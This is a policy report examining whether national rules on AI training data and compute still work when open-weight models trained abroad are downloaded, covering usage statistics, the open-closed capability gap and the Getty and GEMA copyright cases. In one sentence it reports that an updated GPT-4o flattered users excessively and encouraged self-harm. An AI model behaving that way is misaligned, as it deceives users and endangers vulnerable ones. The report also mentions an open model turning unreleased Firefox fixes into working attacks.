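# Do National Rules on AI Training Inputs Matter Once Open Weights Cross Borders?

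## What are rules on training inputs, and why do open weights complicate them?

Developers train an AI model by running a very large computation over a very large amount of data. The data, the training methods and the computing power, or compute, are the model's training inputs, and many governments restrict them. Copyright law limits which books and pictures a developer may copy, and privacy law limits what a developer may do with personal records. China caps the share of illegal content in a data source. The European Union and California place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of compute. In this report, an "input rule" is any legal restriction or duty of this kind.

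Rules on training inputs bind developers, but most people who use AI are not developers. Many of the capable models available to them are open-weight, meaning the developer posts the finished model online for anyone to download, run and change. Suppose an invented country, Norland, bans training on recordings of people's voices without the speakers' consent. Companies in Norland may no longer build a speech model from old podcasts and customer-service calls unless the speakers have agreed. A company in a country with no such ban builds a model from recordings like these without consent and posts it online. Within a week, people in Norland are running it on their laptops, mostly to read articles aloud but in a few cases to impersonate someone's bank manager. Whether the ban has achieved anything depends on what Norland wanted from it.

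### From raw data to a file of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes developing an AI model as a series of stages. A law can restrict something different at each stage.

Developers start by collecting and cleaning training data, much of it from the open web. The obvious legal issue is copying. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026), a position paper, argues that acquiring the data and training on it both legally count as copying, so a developer needs permission or an exception for each. Japan has an exception for information analysis, but it does not cover uses that unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner.

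Rules on training inputs also cover content and personal data, and China's are unusually specific. Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a company must sample a source before collecting from it, and may not collect there if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy." It must sample again after collection, with the same limit. Using personal information requires the person's consent, and using sensitive personal information requires separate consent. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University, caution that the stricter parts may be hard to enforce while Chinese companies are releasing models so fast.

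Some data is dangerous in itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data. These limits would take effect earlier than a ban on training, because a developer who cannot get the data cannot train on it, lawfully or not.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a network of connected nodes. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers struggle to remove it later.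 So a government that wants to change what a model knows has its best chance during pre-training or earlier.

Compute is the new input that a law can restrict during pre-training. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 (Kumar and Manning 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

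A pre-trained model has broad knowledge but is not yet a good assistant. Developers make it one through post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones). A law can restrict the methods and labour used in post-training. The Chinese standard, for instance, requires companies to test the people who label training examples, and it bars anyone from reviewing labels in a task where they did the labelling.

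Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also belongs to this stage. It can take very little data. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. A law could forbid distillation, but a law that only counts compute will mostly miss it. The usual count adds pre-training to post-training, and according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, it often leaves out distillation and the generation of synthetic data. Distillation also opens a gap in Norland's ban, because a company there could have the foreign speech model speak a million sentences and train on those without using any recordings of people.

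*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that restrictive copyright law inhibits fine-tuning at home as well as pre-training, even when the model comes from abroad. Norland's ban has the same side effect. Its hospitals may run the foreign speech model as it is, but they need their patients' consent to tune it to the local accent on recordings of them.

The developer ends up with a file of weights that doesn't list the data used to train the model. Most open releases leave out the datasets and the training code, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, notes that someone who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model with a different data mixture. An inspector in Norland could have the complete speech model on a memory stick and still have no direct way to look up whose voices were used to train it.

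### A model on a server and a model on a disk

Many of the best-known models run only on the developer's servers, which receive users' requests and send back answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says this lets the developer monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer knowing.

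Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It gave up that option with gpt-oss-120b, which it later released with open weights. That model has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing their copies.

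Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but nobody can reverse the release. Their view carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, is a Chinese model developer. Nobody can count the copies in use either. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, observe that users can run these models on any adequate machine, so there is no central record of where they end up.

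Open weights are still not equally available to everybody. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The largest models also need substantial hardware and expertise to run, so many businesses will rent access from firms that run the models on their own machines. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, calls these firms managed inference providers. A regulator can contact such a firm, which has an address and a bank account. But Norland's speech model fits on a laptop, so people can run it without a provider.

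### Where a rule can attach

Norland could apply its ban to the act of training, so that anyone who trains on the recordings in Norland breaks it. Copyright traditionally works this way. The law of the country where training takes place determines whether the training is lawful, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *The AI Act* (2024). In theory, a developer can train where the law is mild and then sell everywhere.

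The ban could instead apply to supply, so that anyone offering a speech model in Norland would have to meet the consent requirement, wherever the model was trained. This is a market-access condition, and the EU AI Act has one for copyright. China also uses this approach, although its rules read like rules on training. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, but only if they offer a service to the public in mainland China. The measures don't cover a university that trains a model and keeps it in the lab. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the authorities may take technical measures against it, presumably by blocking it.

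Norland could instead forbid anyone to imitate a real person's voice without permission, however the software learned to do it. This would be a deployment rule, which is any restriction or duty on the supply, hosting or use of a finished model.

A ban on training doesn't cover the downloaded speech model, because the training happened abroad. It is less clear whether a ban on supply would cover it, since the foreign company posted one file for the whole world and did nothing specifically in Norland, and the resident downloaded the file. A ban on use would apply to people within reach of Norland's police, but it would be hard to enforce because there are a great many of them and they use the model in private at home.

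Part of this situation is regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity in the country whose rules suit it best while still serving other markets. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, use Google Books as their example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where its fair-use defence against copyright claims succeeded, and Europeans could use the resulting service even though scanning in Europe might have been infringement. They argue that digital products lend themselves to arbitrage because customs officers can't seize them at a port. But they also find it fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond by extending their laws abroad.

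A speech company in Norland engages in arbitrage if it moves its training across the border and sells the model back home. The foreign company in the example was abroad all along, may never have heard of the ban, and perhaps earns nothing from Norland's downloads. The result is much the same for residents, but the two cases differ for the government, because threatening to shut a company out of the market works only if the company wants to sell there.

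### What the rule is for

Suppose Norland passed the ban to protect its own people, who did not agree to have their voices copied. Foreign downloads then do little to undermine it. Companies in Norland still leave the recordings alone, and a resident who runs a foreign model takes nobody's voice by doing so. But a foreign developer scraping the open web will pick up some Norlanders' voices, and the ban does not stop that. The ban also does much less to protect the income of Norland's voice actors, because they lose the same work to a synthetic narrator whichever country it comes from.

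Suppose instead that Norland cares how the models used at home were made. Its public may find it distasteful for schools and broadcasters to rely on voices taken without consent. Foreign weights undermine this aim, because each resident who switches to the foreign model is using the kind of model the ban was meant to keep out. The ban might even increase use of the foreign model, if companies in Norland build worse models without the recordings and lose customers to it. The size of this effect depends on how much the recordings improve quality. But if schools and broadcasters stay with models whose makers asked for consent, the ban has partly succeeded, even if other residents use the foreign one.

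The last possibility is that Norland wants to keep a capability out of circulation, in this case cloning a stranger's voice well enough to fool a bank. Partial reductions matter much less for this goal because a fraudster needs only one copy, so a single foreign release can undo the restraint of every developer in Norland. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A national ban can delay access or inconvenience less competent criminals, which may be worthwhile in some cases.

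Real rules often mix these aims. China's consent requirement protects the people in the data, while its 5 percent limit is about the kind of model the public gets. The proposal on pathogen data is almost entirely about capability. One part of a law can therefore succeed while another fails.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the rule

The test for any of these rules is to compare outcomes with and without it, given that foreign weights are available in both cases. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar test for releasing a model, which they call marginal risk, meaning how much the release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies.

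Some invented figures for Norland show why judging the ban requires knowing its aim. Without the ban, companies in Norland would train on the voices of 500,000 residents without consent, and foreign companies on those of another 100,000. The ban stops only the domestic companies, so it cuts the number of residents affected by five-sixths. It cuts the share of speech-model use that relies on voices taken without consent by less than a third, from 100 to 70 percent, because seven users in ten prefer the foreign model to domestic ones trained with consent. It does nothing to prevent voice cloning, which anyone can do with or without the ban.

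The comparison can mislead in two ways. First, it can overlook the combined effect of many countries' decisions. Bengio and colleagues warn that many releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together add a large one. Similarly, if every country decides that its own ban would change nothing because the others' weights are available anyway, no country has a ban, although a joint one might have worked. Second, the comparison can treat the supply of foreign weights as fixed. Developers who release open weights today may stop or change the licence, as *Project Greenhouse* warns the organisations that depend on them. Norland would keep the speech model it has, but that model would slowly go out of date.

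## How much AI use rests on open weights trained abroad?

Norland is invented, but people in many real countries run models that a foreign company trained and posted online. There is no central record of the copies in use, so researchers instead count how often people download a model, build on it, send it requests through a paid service or use it in a scientific paper. Most of these counts show Chinese models gaining quickly since early 2025. They are much less informative about which countries the users live in, which is what a government considering a rule would want to know.

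### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT, mainly by their downloads from Hugging Face. Up to July 2025 they used monthly figures from Hugging Face for the leading developers. After that they used a program to record every model's total each day. By March 2026 the models had 2.04 billion downloads in total, up from 339 million a year earlier.

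Lambert and Brand sort models by where the company that made them is headquartered. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models led with 177 million downloads to China's 97 million. Most of the change comes from Qwen, the Chinese technology company Alibaba's model family, which had 942 million downloads. Some of the overall growth may come from the method, since Lambert and Brand filtered suspicious spikes only from the data before August 2025.

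Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, models made by adapting another model, usually through fine-tuning. They traced each derivative to its origin using the Hugging Face tag that names its parent model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only repackage a model to run on a home computer. The share of new derivatives with a Chinese parent rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share with a European parent, usually a model from the French company Mistral, fell from 58 percent to 4 percent.

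The third set of figures comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models. It counts tokens, the short chunks of text (often a word or part of one) that a model processes. Among open models, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. Individual developers' shares also change quickly. Meta's models had 37.4 percent of the tokens in January 2025 and none by August. One model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, released in December 2025, had 27.2 percent by January 2026.

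These figures count downloads, not users, and a download is any request for a model's files, by a person or a program. A software company whose automated tests fetch a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that fetches it once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds one. Small models are the cheapest to use in automated tests, and models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads. Some downloads also happen on other sites, such as ModelScope.

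Lambert and Brand accept these problems but note that all the usage data they could find shows the same trend. That is decent evidence for the direction of the change but weaker evidence for its size. They also found that large American models do well against others of similar size. Six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its size class had at the same age. DeepSeek V3.2, a well-known Chinese model, never reached tenth place in its size class.

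Estimates also depend on which models are counted. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and American developers for 15.8 percent, which leaves two-thirds to everyone else. Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and many specialised models, so their data would not cover a model like Norland's speech model.

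Automated downloads don't distort OpenRouter's figures, because tokens measure work that a model actually did. But the figures cover only one company's customers, who presumably like to try different models. They include only the ten most-used open models each month and exclude requests sent directly to a developer's own service. Neither OpenRouter nor Hugging Face can observe which models a hospital or ministry runs on its own machines after downloading them.

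### What scientists and programmers use

Unlike download counts, scientific papers cover closed models and usually identify the model the researchers used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models. Software then filtered out papers that only mentioned a model, and removed the now-common statements that ChatGPT helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used a model in their research.

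Many of those papers compare a long list of models, so including Qwen shows little about what the authors prefer. Dunivin therefore looks separately at papers that use only one family of models. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of these used an open-weight family, and about 61 percent of those used a Chinese one, so roughly 27 percent of single-family papers relied on a Chinese open-weight family. This may slightly overstate the use of downloaded weights, because papers that used Qwen through Alibaba's paid service probably count as well.

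The 27 percent combines two very different groups of scientists. Adjusting for research field and date, Dunivin estimated that papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1 percent chance of using a Chinese open-weight family in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2 percent, with another 18.5 percent for open weights from elsewhere and about 72 percent for closed models. American and European scientists seem to depend on Chinese weights much less than the download figures suggest.

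This comparison is limited because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The open-weight share was 35.8 percent among single-family papers with a known country and 44.0 percent among all single-family papers, so papers without a known country are more likely to use open weights. If their authors are mostly in China, as Dunivin's data on names weakly suggests, the 9.2 percent estimate for everyone else is about right. Otherwise, it is too low.

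In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks, the copies of projects that programmers make in their own accounts on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. American and Chinese programmers forked the main open-model projects at similar rates just after release. American interest then levelled off while Chinese interest kept growing. Chinese programmers also made heavy use of American models, so programmers in both countries depend on foreign weights.

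Jin and colleagues assigned forks to countries by time of day. They counted forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American, which assigns three-quarters of the day to China. If the clock is Universal Time, as it normally is in GitHub's records, a fork made at lunchtime in Paris or breakfast time in New York counts as Chinese. The comparison between the two countries is therefore rough, and the study can't show anything about Europe. A fork also usually copies a project's code and documents but not its weights, which are stored on another site.

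The same study provides some of the little evidence available on commercial use. American patents often name Llama, ChatGPT or Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from naming a Chinese model in a patent. Alternatively, some companies may experiment with Chinese models but build their products on others. The patents are consistent with either explanation, and regulators' lack of information probably matters most for use inside companies.

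### What share could a rule on domestic developers touch?

If a government's restriction on training data binds only developers based in that country, it can affect at most those developers' share of use, even if all of them obey. European developers' models account for 163 million of the 2.04 billion total downloads, or 8 percent. The table gives the corresponding shares for China and the United States and for the other measures, using figures from Lambert and Brand and, in the last row, from Dunivin.

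| Share of open-model use, by home of the developer | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads up to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Downloads between March 2025 and March 2026 | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | at most 26% | 4% |
| OpenRouter tokens, January 2026 | 73% | at most 27% | at most 27% |
| Single-family papers using open weights, early 2026 | 61% | at least 25% | at least 2% |

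On these numbers, a European rule that bound only European developers would leave more than nine-tenths of open-model downloads unaffected. An American rule could affect about a third, and a Chinese rule more than half. A rule in Norland, or in any real country without a developer on Lambert and Brand's list, would affect none, however well it worked.

A serious limitation is that these shares are worldwide. Models from European companies account for 8 percent of all downloads, but nobody has published their share of downloads made in Europe, where Mistral may well be more popular. A company's headquarters is also an imperfect guide to where it trains its models, which is what matters for a ban on training.

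The table understates the reach of a rule that, like Norland's, also covers domestic fine-tuning. When a company in Munich fine-tunes Qwen, the derivative counts as Chinese in these data, even though German law governs the fine-tuning. Such cases may be common, since 70 percent of new derivatives descend from Chinese models, but Hugging Face's tags don't include where the developers live.

The table also overstates how quickly any rule would have an effect, because a restriction on training applies only to models not yet trained, and older models can stay popular for a long time. Meta released few new models in the year before February 2026, but 11 percent of that month's new derivatives were still based on its Llama family, which had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten half a year before. A new rule might therefore affect paid traffic within months but take years to affect what people download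 and adapt. Withdrawing an old model doesn't get rid of it either. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) documents that copies re-uploaded by other people stay available after the original disappears.

### How far behind the best closed models

Foreign open weights weaken a national rule only where they are good enough to replace the models the rule affects. The usual measure is how long ago a closed model first performed as well.

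*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, a lag of about six months.

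A lag of this kind grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so any figure for it depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Raschka also notes that companies may have had better models in private before they released them, which would make the true gap longer.

Over a longer period the average is similar. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

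The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Epoch concluded that open models were six to seven months behind. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

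The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests on slightly older open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two results are close enough that the difference probably comes from which tests each group used and which models were out at the time.

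The size of the gap can depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data, which would inflate open models' scores more if their developers take less care to remove those questions. In that case, the three-month gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an underestimate for someone with an unusual task.

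However, a model can be months behind and still be very capable. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. For a government that wants to keep a capability out of circulation, the gap is a rough guide to how long it has after a closed model first shows that capability. On these figures, that is between three months and most of a year, provided developers abroad keep releasing weights.

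### Will companies keep releasing weights?

Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. However, Alibaba had first published the weights of a Max model only in August, with Qwen3.8-Max, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), so the change is smaller than it sounds. The company also plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

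If Alibaba keeps to that plan, the download figures may hardly change, because Qwen's lead comes mostly from small models. The plan could matter more for the most capable models. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba's launch figures put Qwen4-Max ahead of both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding. It came first on four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. If it really is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, people abroad can no longer download the best Chinese model.

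What Alibaba does next matters a great deal, because its Qwen models account for 46 percent of the downloads Lambert and Brand counted and were the parent of 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. If Alibaba closed its small models too, the supply of foreign weights would probably shrink more than it would under any European rule on training, at least until other developers released replacements.

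Other companies are still releasing open weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks before Alibaba's launch, and Amazon published Ergo's two weeks after. Mozilla also reports that in the summer of 2026 a major American lab returned to open weights and Washington debated a ban but decided against it.

Whether this lasts depends largely on money. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. He expects businesses to use them increasingly for repetitive tasks, which would attract investment in small, efficient models. That fits Alibaba's approach of selling its expensive model and releasing its cheap ones for free. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues doubted whether Chinese developers could build a lasting business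 on open releases.

Chinese government support has also helped open models. Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that it will continue, although President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. American policy may have unintentionally helped them too. Jin and colleagues studied the weeks around four American policy events, three of them export controls on chips, and found that forks of language-model projects rose far more on the Chinese side than on the American one. They suggest that programmers who might lose access to foreign technology value models they can run themselves more highly. Their crude method of telling the countries apart weakens this result, but if they are right, restricting one training input, compute, helped build the supply of open weights that now complicates restrictions on the others.

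For foreign regulators, Qwen4-Max is easier to deal with than Qwen3.8-Max, because customers can reach it only through Alibaba's own services.

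## Does copyright law reach a model trained in another country?

Suppose a developer overseas trained an open-weight model on a Munich novelist's books without her permission, and companies in Munich now run it. Her chances of suing successfully under German law depend on where the copying took place and whether the model file those companies downloaded counts as a copy of her novels. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on the second question.

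### The law of the place of copying

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs only acts done there, as Quintais explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). The overseas developer copied the novels onto servers in its own country, so the law there determines whether it needed permission. Releasing the model in Europe afterwards doesn't change this, as MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains. Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act implies that developers must follow EU copyright rules wherever they train, but only as a condition of supplying models in the EU.

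A German court might still agree to hear the novelist's case. EU law covers jurisdiction and choice of law in separate regulations, which Milejska (2026) analyses in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*. Brussels I bis determines which country's courts have jurisdiction, and Rome II determines which country's law they apply. The novelist could therefore get a hearing in Munich but have to argue about the training under the law of the developer's country.

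A novelist whose books were used to train a model abroad can rely on German law only if someone copies her work in Germany. Every company that downloads the model there stores its weights, which are billions of numbers, on a disk. If the weights amount to a copy of her novels, German law governs the download, even if the training was legal where it happened. If they don't, nobody in Germany has copied her books, at least until the model outputs a passage from one of them.

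### Why Getty dropped its claim about training

Getty Images owns a large archive of photographs. It sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights people can download. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its images without consent to train the model, and that some generated pictures closely resembled Getty's or carried its watermark (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*).

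Getty abandoned its claim about training before the judge could rule on it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training or development in the United Kingdom. It also abandoned its claims about the model's outputs and Getty's database rights. Stability's London headquarters didn't help Getty, because the training claim depended on where the copying took place.

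Getty withdrew its training claim so late that the judge, Joanna Smith, later had wording added to an order to make clear that she had not decided it, as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports. British law on training is therefore still unsettled. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not reach companies that train abroad. That is right about the training itself, but Getty also made an argument about what happens when the finished model arrives in Britain.

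### Weights as an imported article

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers people who make infringing copies and people who deal in them (secondary infringement). So a publisher can sue the importer of pirated books when the printer is out of reach. Getty argued that Stability had acted like such an importer by making Stable Diffusion available in the UK.

According to Wilkins, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model, or had possessed, sold, hired out or offered it in the UK. Getty also had to prove that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy," and that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

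Under section 27 of the Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This gets around territoriality for books and records, which can be illegal to import even if they were legal where they were made. If the same rule covered AI models, developers would gain much less by training abroad.

Smith held, as Getty had argued, that an "article" need not be a physical object, so a downloaded model can be one. If she had decided otherwise, Getty's theory would have failed for every model that people download.

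She then held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because, to be one, it must at some point have contained a copy of Getty's works, even temporarily, and it never had. She wrote that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" because they are the product of patterns learned in training. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* states more generally that using infringing copies to create something else does not make that thing an infringing copy.

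Getty had conceded that the model didn't store its images, so the judgment gives little guidance on models that do store some of their training data. Few photographers could afford to lose a case like this. Getty won only a limited finding about trade marks in older versions of the model, and according to Popple and Acton, two lawyers who analysed the appeal, it must pay 69.4 percent of Stability's costs, starting with almost £4.4 million.

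### What the appeal could change

In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She said the legal point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software generally (Tobitt, 2025).

On appeal, Getty argues that an article can meet the definition in section 27 without being a copy of anything, as long as making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Making Stable Diffusion involved copying Getty's photographs into a training dataset. Getty says this would have been infringement if Stability had done it in the UK, so the model qualifies even though it contains no photographs. Smith had read "making" more narrowly, as producing a copy, which excludes a process that involves infringement along the way but results in something else.

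Popple and Acton consider the point arguable either way. Getty's reading follows the words of the definition closely, but it could cover much more than AI. On that reading, a car might be an infringing copy of a repair manual if its engineers had worked from a pirated version of the manual, and a dealer who knew this could be liable for importing the car. Popple and Acton expect the Court of Appeal to keep such consequences in mind. They also think the court may well decide that an article must be a physical object after all, in which case Getty would lose for a different reason.

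Getty's appeal is due to be heard in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Popple and Acton say judgments usually follow one to two months after a hearing, so this one is likely between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027.

A win for Getty could make it unlawful to import the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion but leave it lawful to use the same model over the internet. Popple and Acton point out that the weights enter the UK only when somebody downloads them. The web version runs on servers abroad, so using it presumably involves no import. The same distinction might apply to Chinese models, so British companies could face claims for running Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models but not for using its hosted Qwen4-Max.

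A win would also leave questions about open weights unsettled. The Act exempts imports for private and domestic use, so the likely defendants are businesses and the firms that supply them. A claimant would have to show that a business knew, or had reason to believe, that its model was an infringing copy. That would be hard for an obscure model but fairly easy for a well-known one that a court had already ruled against. A court would probably also have to decide whether the training would have infringed copyright if it had been done in Britain, the question that Getty's withdrawal left open.

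### Song lyrics inside a model

Models can memorise parts of their training data and, with the right prompt, sometimes reproduce a passage exactly, though they don't store text the way a hard drive does (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A rightsholder who can show this has a better argument than Getty had, because the work itself may be in the weights.

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used lyrics by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* (2025), the court's main holdings were that memorising a work in the weights reproduces it under EU copyright law, and that showing the memorised lyrics to users both reproduces them and communicates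 them to the public.

The EU definition of reproduction covers direct and indirect copying, temporary or permanent, "by any means and in any form." A set of probabilities that reliably produces a chorus can plausibly fit that definition. The British court never had to consider the point. The law firm Hannes Snellman says the two courts came to completely different conclusions, but much of the difference comes from the evidence. GEMA showed the court lyrics that the models had produced, while Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored none of its pictures. Popple and Acton expect the storage question to remain open until another British case.

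OpenAI also relied on the EU's text and data mining exception, which allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. The Munich court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble a training dataset, but held that it does not cover the lyrics that end up in the model.

Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the ruling, arguing that a copy exists only if somebody can perceive the work through normal use of the medium, and that numbers in a neural network fail that test. He also objects that the court inferred a copy from fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. He would require repeated extraction, longer passages and evidence of economic harm. Finally, he argues that rare, unintended memorisation falls under the EU exception for incidental inclusion of a work in other material.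 The Munich court rejected this argument because it read the exception as requiring the other material to be a work itself. Wyczik replies that the directive refers to "other material," not "other work," and that the French and German versions are equally broad. His reading seems to fit the text better, though it is harder to call memorisation incidental once a developer knows that it happens regularly.

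According to Okoń, most German and international scholars agree with the court that memorisation is reproduction. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, disagree because nobody can identify a particular work among the model's weights. Okoń worries that an order to stop reproducing a memorised song may amount to an order to stop using the model, because developers can't selectively remove the song. He suggests limiting liability to developers who reproduce works intentionally or fail to take reasonable precautions.

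No appeal ruling in OpenAI's case has been widely reported. Conventus Law, writing after the same court's next AI judgment in July 2026, says the judges built on their earlier reasoning and mentions no higher-court ruling on it. The position in Germany could therefore still change.

### How much does a model memorise?

Wyczik cites an estimate that a language model stores about 3.6 bits of information per weight. A model with a billion weights could then store about 450 megabytes, while developers train on hundreds of gigabytes or more. He concludes that models cannot store entire works verbatim.

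The arithmetic shows only that a model can't store everything. If the lyrics of a song take up 1,500 bytes, a capacity of 450 megabytes is enough for 300,000 songs. Most of that capacity surely goes to other things, but the estimate doesn't rule out that the model has stored the lyrics of a few hundred famous songs.

The Munich court considered a similar argument in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model turns written prompts into music. Suno said its weights could not hold even 1 percent of the training data. The judges replied that GEMA was claiming only six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young." They also relied on research linking memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data, a mechanism Suno itself had described for popular songs.

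To gather evidence, GEMA's staff gave Suno's model a song's lyrics, its title and a style tag, but nothing about the melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and some of the resulting tracks contained the original melodies. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked these matches by entering the full lyrics. The judges disagreed, because the same lyrics can fit entirely different tunes and repeating a prompt does not push a model toward any particular one.

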